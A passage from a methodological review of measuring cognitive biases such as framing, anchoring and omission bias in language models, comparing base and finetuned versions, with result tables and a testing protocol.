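If probabilities are not available, the tester can ask for a rating, or make the gamble gradually more attractive until the model chooses each option fairly often in the neutral version. Both frames must get the same change.

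In anchoring tests, the equivalent problem arises when the model can already answer the question. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions and found a median anchoring index of exactly 0. On invented quantities, such as facts about nonexistent commodities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01. The model could already answer the general-knowledge questions, while for the invented quantities the anchor was the only number available, so these results are not evidence that it resists anchors in one case but not the other. Questions that the model can partly answer would be more informative, but Bose did not include any.

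In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) tried to solve this problem with a task that GPT-3 could not answer from memory. The model had to complete a line of code with the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols. The lines above contained either small numbers (10 to 29) or large ones (71 to 90). The table gives the average estimates.

| Content of the earlier lines | After small numbers | After large numbers |
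|---|---|---|
| One number | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| Two numbers | 41.1 | 39.9 |
| Another string and its length | 45.8 | 42.0 |
| Two other strings and their lengths | 48.9 | 46.3 |

Shaki and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 showed no anchoring effect, although an earlier study had reported one. If anything, the estimates moved slightly away from the anchors, so the null result wasn't due to fixed answers. But the result comes from 840 queries per variant on a single, unusual task. GPT-3 was never asked whether the string was longer or shorter than the anchor, and in real code an unrelated number on an earlier line has no bearing on the length of a string. The experiment shows that a number in the prompt doesn't always pull the answer towards it, but not that anchors had no effect on GPT-3 in ordinary questions.

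### Refusals and unreadable answers

Most scoring programs drop answers they cannot use. This does little harm if such answers are rare and equally common in every condition, but a frame that mentions deaths may well cause more refusals than one that mentions survivors.

Suppose a model would choose the sure option in 60 of 100 runs under either frame, but in the loss frame it refuses in 30 of those 60 runs because it will not recommend a plan under which people certainly die. That leaves 30 sure choices and 40 gambles, so the sure option's share of answers falls from 60% to 43%. The refusals account for the entire 17-point gap.

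The tester can see how much the refusals matter by counting them first as sure choices and then as gambles. In this example, the loss-frame share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and the gap from 0 to 30 points. If the gap's range includes zero, as it does here, the usable answers alone can't establish a framing effect.

Bose ran into this problem in an experiment on favouritism between groups, a different bias. When the prompt named the study and used the classic groups, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between them in 23.8% of runs. Adding a sentence describing the model as agreeable reduced this to 2.5%, and one describing it as sceptical reduced it to 1.9%. The favouritism scores in these conditions therefore came from differently filtered sets of answers. Bose's program at first recorded the refusals as formatting errors, because it searched for phrases with straight apostrophes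 and the model wrote curly ones. Reading a few dozen of the rejected answers would reveal a mistake like this.

Missing answers can also make a weak model look less biased than it is. In the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, the smallest Llama model had a surprisingly low average bias but failed to choose an option in 33% of tests.

### Recognition of a famous experiment

A model trained on text about the disease problem might reproduce the published result without being sensitive to framing in general. Bose tried to distinguish recall from general sensitivity by using both the classic disease problem and an invented scenario about logistics failures with the same structure. The prompt also varied, either naming the psychological experiment or presenting the same choice as a routine task. Some prompts began with a persona, such as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing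 with others".

The table shows the sure-option gap as a proportion, so 0.619 means 61.9 percentage points. Each figure rests on about 160 answers per frame.

| Scenario | Persona | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | None | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| Invented | None | 0.019 | 0.787 |
| Classic | Sceptical | 0.037 | −0.319 |
| Invented | Sceptical | −0.144 | −0.456 |

Without a persona, the framing effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. It was also larger on the invented scenario. This counts against the simplest form of contamination, in which gpt-oss-120B recalls the published percentages, because recall should have produced a larger effect on the text most likely to be in its training data. With an agreeable persona, the effects on the two scenarios were about equal (0.562 and 0.537), which still doesn't fit recall of one specific result.

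The model may instead have learned how a framing experiment is supposed to turn out and produced that result. It may also behave differently whenever it recognises a test, or may have taken the experiment's name as a hint about what to do. Bose suggests naming the wrong experiment in the prompt, for example by introducing the framing problem as an anchoring study, but has not yet tried this. If the gap survived, being told about any experiment would seem to be enough, whereas if it disappeared, the specific name would matter.

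The near-zero results are also weaker evidence than they seem. When the prompt had no persona and did not name the experiment, the model chose the sure option almost every time in both frames, which left little room for a gap between them. With the sceptical persona, the model chose the sure option around 50% of the time, and the gap was still not clearly positive. This suggests that this ceiling effect is not the whole explanation, but the persona may have changed other things too.

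When the prompt named the experiment, the single sentence giving the model a sceptical persona reversed the effect, so the model took the gamble more often in the gain frame. A model told it is comfortable disagreeing may do the opposite of what the experiment is known to find. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the way researchers set up a simulated participant had large and irregular effects on how well models reproduced 12 human studies. A test of a model's ordinary behaviour should therefore include neither a persona nor the name of the experiment.

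Bose's framing results show that when a study names the experiment in its prompts, it may be measuring the influence of the name. The results come from one model and one scenario of each kind, so they aren't enough to estimate how often naming an experiment creates an effect.

For anchoring, Valencia-Clavijo kept the original United Nations question as a check that the method could detect an effect, but left it out of the totals because the models might have memorised it. The totals used five other questions, such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. Each appeared once with the original anchors of 10 and 65 and once with a different pair also 55 points apart. Valencia-Clavijo measured the change in the answer's expected value, calculated over whole percentages from 0 to 100.

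| Model | Shift on the original question | Range of shifts on the other ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.8 points | −5.9 to 53.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 26.8 points | 11.6 to 35.7 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 11.9 points | 13.2 to 29.2 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 10.5 points | 4.3 to 10.6 |
| Phi-2 | 9.5 points | 1.5 to 12.1 |
| GPT-2 | 4.9 points | 3.6 to 13.4 |

Only Llama-2-7B shifted more on the famous question than on any of the others, so judging that model by the famous question alone would have exaggerated its anchoring. The estimates moved towards the anchor in 58 of the 60 other tests, so the effect in these small models does not depend on the famous question. However, the new questions closely resemble it, and Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges that they do not rule out contamination. Questions on unrelated subjects would be a stronger test.

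### Repeated runs and single items

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compared order effects with ordinary variation between runs. The researchers sent 493 comparisons to the model Jev a second time, unchanged, and it picked a different winner in 1.4% of them. Reversing the order of the options changed the winner far more often, in 8.8% and 8.5% of cases in two experiments.

The direction of these order effects varied more than their frequency. Jev slightly favoured the second option in the first experiment and had almost no overall preference in the other. Testers therefore need to run every new set of items in both orders, because they can't measure a model's position preference once and subtract it from later results.

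Repeated runs measure only the variation in one trained model's answers, and training the same model again with a different random seed can also change its behaviour. Repeated runs also don't show whether a result holds for other questions, as Imperatrice and colleagues demonstrated with the conjunction fallacy, a related error in which people judge two things together as more likely than one of them alone. They asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 runs and an edited version wrongly in all 500, so either result alone would have seemed conclusive.

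They then wrote 30 more versions. Jev was always right on eleven, always wrong on nine, and wrong in 54% of all runs. In two versions, changing the order of the options took its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

If the true shifts vary between items with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the 95% margin of error around the average shift is about 37 points with five items and about 11 with thirty, however many runs each item gets.

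### A protocol

The numbers below are rules of thumb for a test of moderate size.

1. Write at least 30 items on varied subjects. Add the famous version as a separate check and leave it out of the average.
2. Run the control or neutral prompts several times. Revise or replace items on which the model gives the same answer more than about 90% of the time. Collect fresh control answers for the final score, so that chance results in this screening don't affect it.
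3. Give the model every version of every item in a new conversation, without naming the experiment or assigning a persona. If there are answer options, use both orders in every condition.
4. Repeat each prompt at least ten times with the sampling settings that people will use in practice. Save the probabilities too if the model provides them.
5. Sort the answers into choices, refusals and unreadable text, and count each type separately for every condition. Read a sample of the answers that the program rejected. If refusals differ between conditions, calculate the score with refusals counted first one way and then the other.
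6. Average over the two orders and calculate one shift per item. Report the flip rate between orders and the rate at which answers change on identical repeats.
7. Calculate the confidence interval from the item shifts, and report how many items moved in the expected direction. A large average that comes from three items is a finding about those three items.
8. Run a smaller set again with the experiment named, and once more with the wrong name. If the effect appears only with a name, report it as an effect of the name.

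## Comparing a base model with its finetuned version

To find out how finetuning changes a bias, researchers give the same prompts to a base model and its finetuned version and compare the scores. The two models have the same architecture and pretraining, so a difference between their scores should come from the later training. Comparing two companies' chatbots cannot isolate the effect of finetuning, because the chatbots differ in many other ways.

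The main difficulty is that base models are bad at answering choice questions. Suppose a model uses the content of the options in a share c of its runs, and in the rest picks at random or by position. If the tester has balanced the order of the options, then

measured gap = c · gap in the runs where the model uses the content

If a base model uses the content in 20% of runs, and the sure-option gap is 50 points in those runs and zero in the rest, its measured gap is 10 points. If finetuning raises that share to 90% and lowers the gap in those runs to 30 points, the measured gap rises to 27 points. Finetuning then appears to have nearly tripled the framing effect, although the effect has shrunk in the runs where the model uses the content.

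A low bias score from a base model can mean that its answers are consistent or that they barely depend on the question. A few items with an obvious answer help to tell these apart. If the model chooses saving 300 crates over saving 200 only slightly more than half the time, a score of zero on framing items is not evidence of consistency.

### The origin of the claim that finetuning amplifies bias

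The claim that finetuning amplifies cognitive biases comes largely from *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak et al., released in 2023 and published in 2024). The paper tested the certainty effect, the decoy effect and belief bias. It did not test anchoring or gain-loss framing, though they are related to the biases it tested.

The certainty effect is a special attraction to outcomes that are guaranteed. One control prompt offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment prompt multiplies both chances by four, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. If u is the value of a prize and winning nothing is worth zero, then

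0.20 · u(4000) > 0.25 · u(3000) exactly when 0.80 · u(4000) > u(3000)

Someone who prefers the $4,000 gamble in the first pair should therefore prefer it in the second, however cautious they are, but many people switch to the certain $3,000. The bias score is the share of treatment prompts in which the model picks the $3,000 option, minus the share of control prompts in which it does. This effect resembles risky-choice framing, except that the two prompts offer different gambles instead of describing the same one in different ways.

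In the decoy effect, adding an unattractive option makes a similar but better one more popular. In the control condition, for example, people choose between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60. The treatment adds a third phone that is clearly worse than the second but not clearly worse than the first, and more people then choose the second.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. Consider the argument "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent." The conclusion is plausible, but the argument is invalid because the transparent gems might all be of other kinds. The control prompts replace "diamonds" and "gems" with invented words.

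OpenAI's davinci-002 is an instruction-tuned successor to GPT-3, and davinci-003 was also trained with RLHF. In the table, "decoy, expensive" and "decoy, cheaper" indicate whether the decoy is meant to promote the more expensive or the cheaper product.

| Model | Certainty | Decoy, expensive | Decoy, cheaper | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
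| davinci-002 | 0.24 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003 | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Most scores are higher for the finetuned models than for their base models, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF introduce or amplify these biases. The increase in the certainty effect from T5 to Flan-T5 was not statistically significant. The GPT comparison is harder to interpret than the other two because OpenAI has not published everything that changed between those models.

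### Do the base models' low scores mean consistency?

Itzhak and colleagues took the base models' answers from option probabilities and the finetuned models' answers mostly from generated text. In a small check, they also applied their probability correction to the finetuned models and got similar results. This suggests that the finetuned models' scores don't depend much on the method, but the base models' scores are more doubtful.

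In the decoy tests, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time. The researchers used every possible order of the options, so it is easy to calculate the score this habit produces. With two options in the control, the promoted product comes last in half of the prompts, and with three options in the treatment, it comes last in a third of them. The score is

1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17

GPT-3 scored −0.15 and −0.17 on the two decoy tests. Both prompts in the certainty test have two options, so the same habit would give 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.00, which is what GPT-3 scored. The researchers describe the habit only for the decoy tests, but GPT-3's certainty score gives no reason to think that the content of the prompts affected its answers more in the certainty test. A model that chose at random would get the same scores, which may also explain T5's −0.15.

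Mistral's results challenge the claim more directly. Itzhak and colleagues added a few examples to the prompt to show the model the format, using arbitrary choices such as a white or a black shirt. The base model's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct had scored without examples. Base Mistral could evidently show the certainty effect before any instruction tuning, but the original prompts had not elicited it.

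This doesn't fully refute the claim, because Mistral-Instruct's certainty score also rose when it saw examples, so it may still be the more biased of the two under equal conditions. The other base models' scores stayed low with examples, either because these models didn't have the biases or because a few examples weren't enough to make them use the content of the options.

In the belief tests, the more accurate GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models were also more biased. This could be because a model has to understand the question before a plausible conclusion can mislead it, or because finetuning taught both the skill and the bias.

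*CogBias*, by Huang and colleagues, also applies the claim to gain-loss framing, repeating from earlier work that instruction-tuned models are sometimes more sensitive to gain and loss frames. *Instructed to Bias* cannot support the claim about framing, because it did not test framing.

### Plain text and chat format

Another confound is the format of the prompt. Finetuned chat models are trained with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, while base models have little or no training on them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured how much the format matters for a related bias. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as "I think the answer is B" when B was wrong, and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong option. Such a cue names an answer and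 may seem to carry information, so the test is closer to a test of flattery or deference than of anchoring.

Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to switch from. In this format, finetuning seemed to increase switching in four of the six models. When both versions of each model received the questions as plain text, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four.

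On questions that both versions answered correctly in plain text, finetuning significantly reduced switching in four of the six models. It increased switching in OLMo-2 from 33% to 43%. This increase was significant when the researchers read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters (p = 0.04), but not when they read them from generated text (p = 0.21).

A careful comparison reports results in both chat format and plain text. Chat format shows how the finetuned model behaves in normal use. Plain text doesn't put the base model at a disadvantage, so it is better for measuring what finetuning changed, but it may understate the finetuned model's bias because people don't use the model that way.

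Base models need very little finetuning or prompting to follow cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues finetuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. It then followed cues at least as often as a version finetuned on 939,000 examples. They also tested the base model without finetuning, on questions where a finetuned model had followed the cue. Putting eight turns of unrelated dialogue before the question raised the share of cued wrong answers from 22% to 69%. This looks like the same effect that format examples had on Mistral.

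The dialogue helped the model answer, but it also made the model more likely to switch to the cued answer. The researchers presented the same eight texts as questions and answers without the chat roles. On the questions that the base model could answer correctly after either version, it switched to the cued answer in 46% of cases with the roles and in none without them. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result suggests that a base model may have learned from its training text that assistants in dialogues tend to go along with users.

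### Anchoring in two model families

The best direct evidence on anchoring comes from *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, by Hillary Owusu, Sarah Wiegreffe and Naomi Feldman. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset. Each prompt listed nine numbers as lettered options, and they recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the letters. Using the same method for every model avoids the difference in measurement that affected the 2023 study.

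The control was also better than in Owusu and Feldman's other experiment. It kept the sentence about the slot machine and replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so only the number differed. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random orders of the options to reduce the influence of position.

In the table, the shift is the change in the probability-weighted average answer, divided by the range of the options. Total variation distance, as before, measures how much probability moved, regardless of direction.

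| Model | Shift, low / high anchor | Questions that moved towards the anchor, low / high | Total variation distance, low / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | −0.112 / +0.134 | 98% / 95% | 0.198 / 0.261 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned | −0.141 / +0.202 | 75% / 82% | 0.369 / 0.442 |
| Llama base | −0.035 / +0.042 | 98% / 87% | 0.061 / 0.097 |
| Llama instruction-tuned | −0.063 / +0.023 | 92% / 65% | 0.154 / 0.160 |

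All four models were anchored on average. Instruction tuning strengthened the effect of both anchors in Qwen. In Llama, it strengthened the effect of low anchors but weakened that of high ones. The options span the range between the two anchors, so the difference between the two shifts approximates an anchoring index based on averages. This index rose from about 0.25 to 0.34 in Qwen, but only from about 0.08 to 0.09 in Llama. The results don't establish that instruction tuning generally amplifies anchoring, because they cover one finetuned model per family and include no confidence intervals for these shifts.

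The finetuned models reacted more strongly to the anchor than the base models did, but less of that reaction was towards the anchor. For low anchors in Qwen, the total variation distance rose by 86%, while the average shift rose by 26%. For high anchors in Llama, the distance rose by about two-thirds, although the shift fell by almost half. The share of questions on which the answer moved towards the anchor fell in all four comparisons.

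The conclusion also depends on how many options the prompt lists. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman counted the questions on which the low anchor lowered the answer and the high anchor also raised it.

| Model | Two options | Five options | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | 27% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen instruction-tuned | 2% | 40% | 66% |
| Llama base | 87% | 76% | 85% |
| Llama instruction-tuned | 38% | 42% | 58% |

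With two options, the instruction-tuned Qwen's answers moved away from low anchors by 0.105 of the range and from high anchors by 0.421. Instruction tuning therefore appears to reverse anchoring in a test with two options but to strengthen it in a test with nine.

### The same change measured in odds

The researchers also measured how the anchor changed the odds of the correct answer against the anchor's own value. They worked with the logarithm of these odds:

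m = log [P(correct answer) / P(anchor's value)]

A fall in m means that the anchor's value has become more likely relative to the correct answer. High anchors lowered m by 0.31 in the Llama base model and by 1.41 in the instruction-tuned one, so they typically reduced the odds of the correct answer against the anchor's value by a factor of 1.4 before finetuning and 4.1 after. In Qwen, m fell by 2.29 before finetuning and 7.10 after. By this measure, finetuning amplified anchoring in both families and for both anchors, even in the case where Llama's average answer moved only about half as far as it had before finetuning.

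The two results are compatible because a large change in the odds can barely change the answer. If the correct answer is 10,000 times as likely as the anchor's value and the anchor reduces this to 2,500 times, the probability of choosing the anchor's value rises by about 0.03 percentage points. Finetuned models often give very uneven probabilities, so their odds can change a lot without any effect that a user would notice. For high anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama, the change in m was only weakly correlated with the shift in the average answer (0.18). The shift is a better measure of what happens to the model's estimates, while m is useful for studying the computation behind them.

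### What instruction tuning changes inside the models

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman used m to look for the parts of each network that carry the anchor's influence. A language model consists of many components that pass information to one another. Some, called attention heads, bring in information from earlier tokens, and others process it at each token. They ranked the connections between components by how much each seemed to contribute to the change in m. They call the set of highest-ranked connections a circuit.

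To test a circuit, they ran the model on the control prompt but replaced its internal values with those from the anchored prompt everywhere except in the circuit's connections. The result was 1 if this restored m to its control level, meaning that the circuit accounted for the anchor's influence, and 0 if it restored nothing.

When the researchers kept the top 5% of connections, about two-thirds of the circuit for low anchors also appeared in the circuit for high anchors, and vice versa. A circuit found with one kind of anchor generally worked for the other in the same model. The models therefore seem to process both kinds of anchor in much the same way.

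The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model also shared about two-thirds of their top connections, but their circuits were less interchangeable. For low anchors in the base Qwen, the model's own circuit restored 92% of the change in m, while the instruction-tuned version's circuit restored only 29%. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the model's own circuit restored 41% and the base version's restored 17%. Circuits for high anchors transferred better, and larger circuits worked well in both versions.

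Instruction tuning seems to have kept most of the mechanism for anchoring but changed which connections matter most. Someone who suppressed anchoring in a base model by editing a few connections would have to check whether the edit still works after finetuning. The circuits do not explain why the shift grew in Qwen and changed unevenly in Llama, and they apply only to this multiple-choice format.

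### Confidence as a predictor of anchoring

In the other experiment, Owusu and Feldman tested which questions a model is most likely to be anchored on. They used the same four models plus two distilled ones, which other developers had finetuned on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Certainty is again the highest probability the model gives any candidate answer when there is no anchor.

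With 50 questions, two anchors and six models, there were 600 measurements of total variation distance. Owusu and Feldman fitted a regression, which estimates how the distance changes with each factor while holding the others constant:

distance = a + b · certainty + c · error + terms for training type, model family and anchor direction

The estimate of b was −0.037, so a model that was one standard deviation more certain than average had a distance about 0.04 lower. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between models and between questions, gave −0.052. The size of the model's error had no detectable effect in either analysis (p = 0.48 and 0.74). The main results also held on 99 questions.

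When Owusu and Feldman combined the models of each type, certainty was a better predictor in the finetuned models than in the base models. The estimate was −0.012 for base models, which is indistinguishable from zero, −0.084 for instruction-tuned models and −0.066 for distilled ones. The results for individual models are less consistent. The table shows them along with the share of questions on which the average answer moved towards the anchor.

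| Model | Effect of certainty on distance | Moved towards low anchor | Moved towards high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | −0.055 | 92% | 92% |
| Llama instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 64% | 78% |
| Llama distilled | −0.066 | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen base | −0.023 | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen instruction-tuned | −0.084 | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen distilled | −0.017 | 74% | 90% |

Certainty predicted resistance about equally well in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama. Its effect was much stronger in the instruction-tuned Qwen than in the base version, but weakest in the distilled Qwen, which comes from a different base model specialised in mathematics. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models assign probabilities on different scales. If one model's highest probability is usually about 0.3 and the other's about 0.6, and both are equally anchored on average, pooling their results hides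 the relationship within each model. If so, finetuning may have made confidence more comparable between models without making it a better predictor within each.

Part of the relationship could also be simple arithmetic. Suppose an anchor raises the log-score of one candidate by b. If that candidate had probability p before, its new probability is

p · e^b / (1 − p + p · e^b)

With b = 1, a candidate rises from 50% to 73% in an undecided model, but only from 1% to 2.7% in a model that is nearly certain of another answer. The prediction remains useful, but it can hold even if the confident model has no special ability to ignore irrelevant numbers.

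Using certainty as a warning sign is difficult in practice because it requires the model's answer without the anchor, and a user's question may already contain one. A program that could find and remove the irrelevant number could use the answer to the cleaned question, so it would not need the warning.

The last two columns show what share of the changes went towards the anchor. In both base models, the share was at least 92%. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, it was exactly half for low anchors, as expected by chance, so the distances there may largely reflect instability. The distilled models moved towards the anchor more consistently than the instruction-tuned ones in all four comparisons, and the difference was largest for low anchors in Llama.

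Movement was also less consistent after instruction tuning in the multiple-choice experiment, but the pattern differed. The instruction-tuned Llama followed low anchors on 64% of questions in this experiment and 92% in the other, and high anchors on 78% and 65%, respectively. The experiments used different controls and answer formats, either of which could explain the difference. They also shared a dataset and four models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated experiments.

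### Yes-or-no questions about moral choices

The most prominent comparison of base and finetuned models on framing, broadly defined, concerns moral decisions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tests whether a model's advice changes when the question is reworded to be about the opposite action. For instance, a person on an important call has a roommate with a serious problem. The question is either whether to leave the call and help or whether to stay on the call and not help. A consistent adviser who answers "no" to the first version should answer "yes" to the second.

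The versions differ in wording but present the same facts, much like the admissions test that asked whether to admit or to reject a student. They do not describe an outcome as a gain or a loss, so the results are only indirect evidence on gain-loss framing.

The first of the four studies compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. It used 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did. A second study with 474 people confirmed this and found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". A third, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum.

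404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people's answers to the Reddit dilemmas differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half of the time whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

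The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) reports that the version finetuned as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version finetuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from finetuning models as chatbots.

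The base model's result alone would be open to the objection that a model answering "yes" and "no" at random would also show neither bias. Centaur makes the conclusion more convincing, because finetuning on people's choices should have taught it to answer such questions, yet it did not develop the biases. Learning to answer is therefore apparently not enough to produce them, and the content of the finetuning data matters. The base model may still have had a weak form of these biases, which Centaur's training may have removed by teaching the model to imitate people.

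Maier told Dolan that training on people's ratings of responses is not enough to detect and avoid such biases. The comparison cannot show that those ratings are the cause, because a chatbot version differs from its base model by every stage of post-training. It also covers only one model family.

### What a "no" measures

A tendency to answer "no" could come from a model's moral judgment, a preference for the word or the word's position in the prompt. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred "no" whether the word meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B labels with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

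Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these explanations in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test asked about 20 moral dilemmas, with both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", and listed "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half. If d₁ is the pull towards "yes" when "yes" comes first and d₂ the pull when "no" comes first, then

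word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

Each effect lies between −1 and 1. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a d₁ of −0.91, the largest in the test. This was the sum of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21, so putting "no" first would reduce the pull towards "no" to −0.49. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for approving or rejecting, which means its apparent harshness came almost entirely from the answer words and their positions.

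GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. Without reasoning, its d₁ was only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary yes-no test. With neutral labels and every order balanced, it still favored the affirmative answer by 0.42, leaning towards approving when asked whether it approved and towards opposing when asked whether it opposed.

Huang's experiment included no base models. Applying the same design to the three Llama versions would show whether chatbot finetuning taught the model to prefer the word "no" or to reject whatever the question proposes. Neutral labels would fix a preference for the word, but not a tendency to reject the proposal.

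### Gain-loss framing and released training stages

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of a base model with its finetuned version on gain-loss framing. In the recent large tests, Zhang and colleagues compared seven finished models and Chandramouli and Gernand compared six, but neither study included the base models. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found that a logically equivalent change to the prompt raised the choice of one option from 4.3% to 68.8% across several model families. It states that a comparison across model families cannot show whether alignment training causes sensitivity to framing.

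A proper test is possible because some developers publish the model after each stage of post-training, so a tester can see when a bias changes. The first stage is usually supervised finetuning on example responses, a form of instruction tuning. The next is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate model to score them. The last is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers have followed other biases through these stages, with different results.

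Gupta and colleagues compared Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after the DPO stage and after the final reinforcement learning stage. Misleading cues raised the probability of the wrong answer more after the final stage in 12 of 13 tests. The cues' effect did not change in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the final stage had changed that model's weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter version, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

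*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) measured a bias toward the more harmless option. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this bias stayed flat through supervised finetuning and rose sharply at the DPO stage. In OLMo 3 32B Think, which went through the same sequence of stages, it stayed near the base model's level throughout. The preference data may explain the difference, since the Instruct model learned from comparisons of chat responses, while the Think model learned from comparisons of a strong and a weak reasoner's work on reasoning tasks.

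A third experiment measured how often a model repeats one answer when many answers are acceptable. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo-3-7B to make thousands of arbitrary choices, such as picking a random butterfly, 30 times each. They counted a prompt as biased if more than 65% of the responses gave the same answer.

| Stage | Prompts with one dominant answer | Dominant answer also survives a change of scenario |
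|---|---|---|
| Base | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| Supervised finetuning | 35.8% | 10.8% |
| DPO | 46.2% | not given here |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 12.6% |

The share in the last column stayed roughly flat through the later stages, including DPO, so nearly all of the growth came from answers that depended on the prompt. For example, after supervised finetuning, Olmo-3-7B answered 42 in 73% of direct requests for a random number, but in only 13% of everyday scenarios such as choosing a raffle ticket. The base model's questions used a different template from the other models', so format may account for part of the first increase.

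These results make it risky to guess what finetuning does to gain-loss framing. If answers become more concentrated at each stage, a finetuned model may pick the sure option every time in both frames, even though its probabilities shift between them. A slight preference may also become a complete reversal when the wording changes. A test on the released stages should therefore record probabilities as well as choices. It should use plain text at every stage, and also chat format where the model supports it. It should also include items with an obvious answer, to check whether the base model's answers depend on the content of the options.

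## Separating the influence of pretraining from that of finetuning

Comparing one base model with its finetuned version can't show whether different instruction data would have led to the same biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, addressed this with cross-tuning, which means finetuning each of two base models on the same two instruction datasets. Models finetuned on the same data should have similar biases if those biases come mainly from the instruction data, while models with the same base should have similar biases if they come mainly from pretraining.

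### Twelve models and 32 biases

Itzhak and colleagues finetuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, Flan and Tulu-2. Flan, the data behind Flan-T5, covers more than 1,000 tasks in a question-and-answer format. Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers used for their own finetuned version, contains longer conversations between users and an assistant. Itzhak and colleagues finetuned each combination of model and dataset three times with different random seeds, which gave 12 models. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of newly added weights.

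Fully finetuning models this size takes a lot of compute, so they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. They checked that this lighter training was good enough using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. After finetuning on its own dataset, OLMo's score rose from 28.6% to 46%, close to the 47% of its developers' finetuned version. T5's score rose from 23% to 51%, compared with 55% for Flan-T5.

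Each model was then tested for 32 biases. Thirty of them, including anchoring and framing, came from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, and the other two, the certainty effect and belief bias, came from the 2023 study *Instructed to Bias*. A model's 32 scores can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases lie close together.

### The clustering test

The researchers divided the models into two groups, first by base and then by instruction data, and measured how well each division fitted the distances between the points. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group:

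silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

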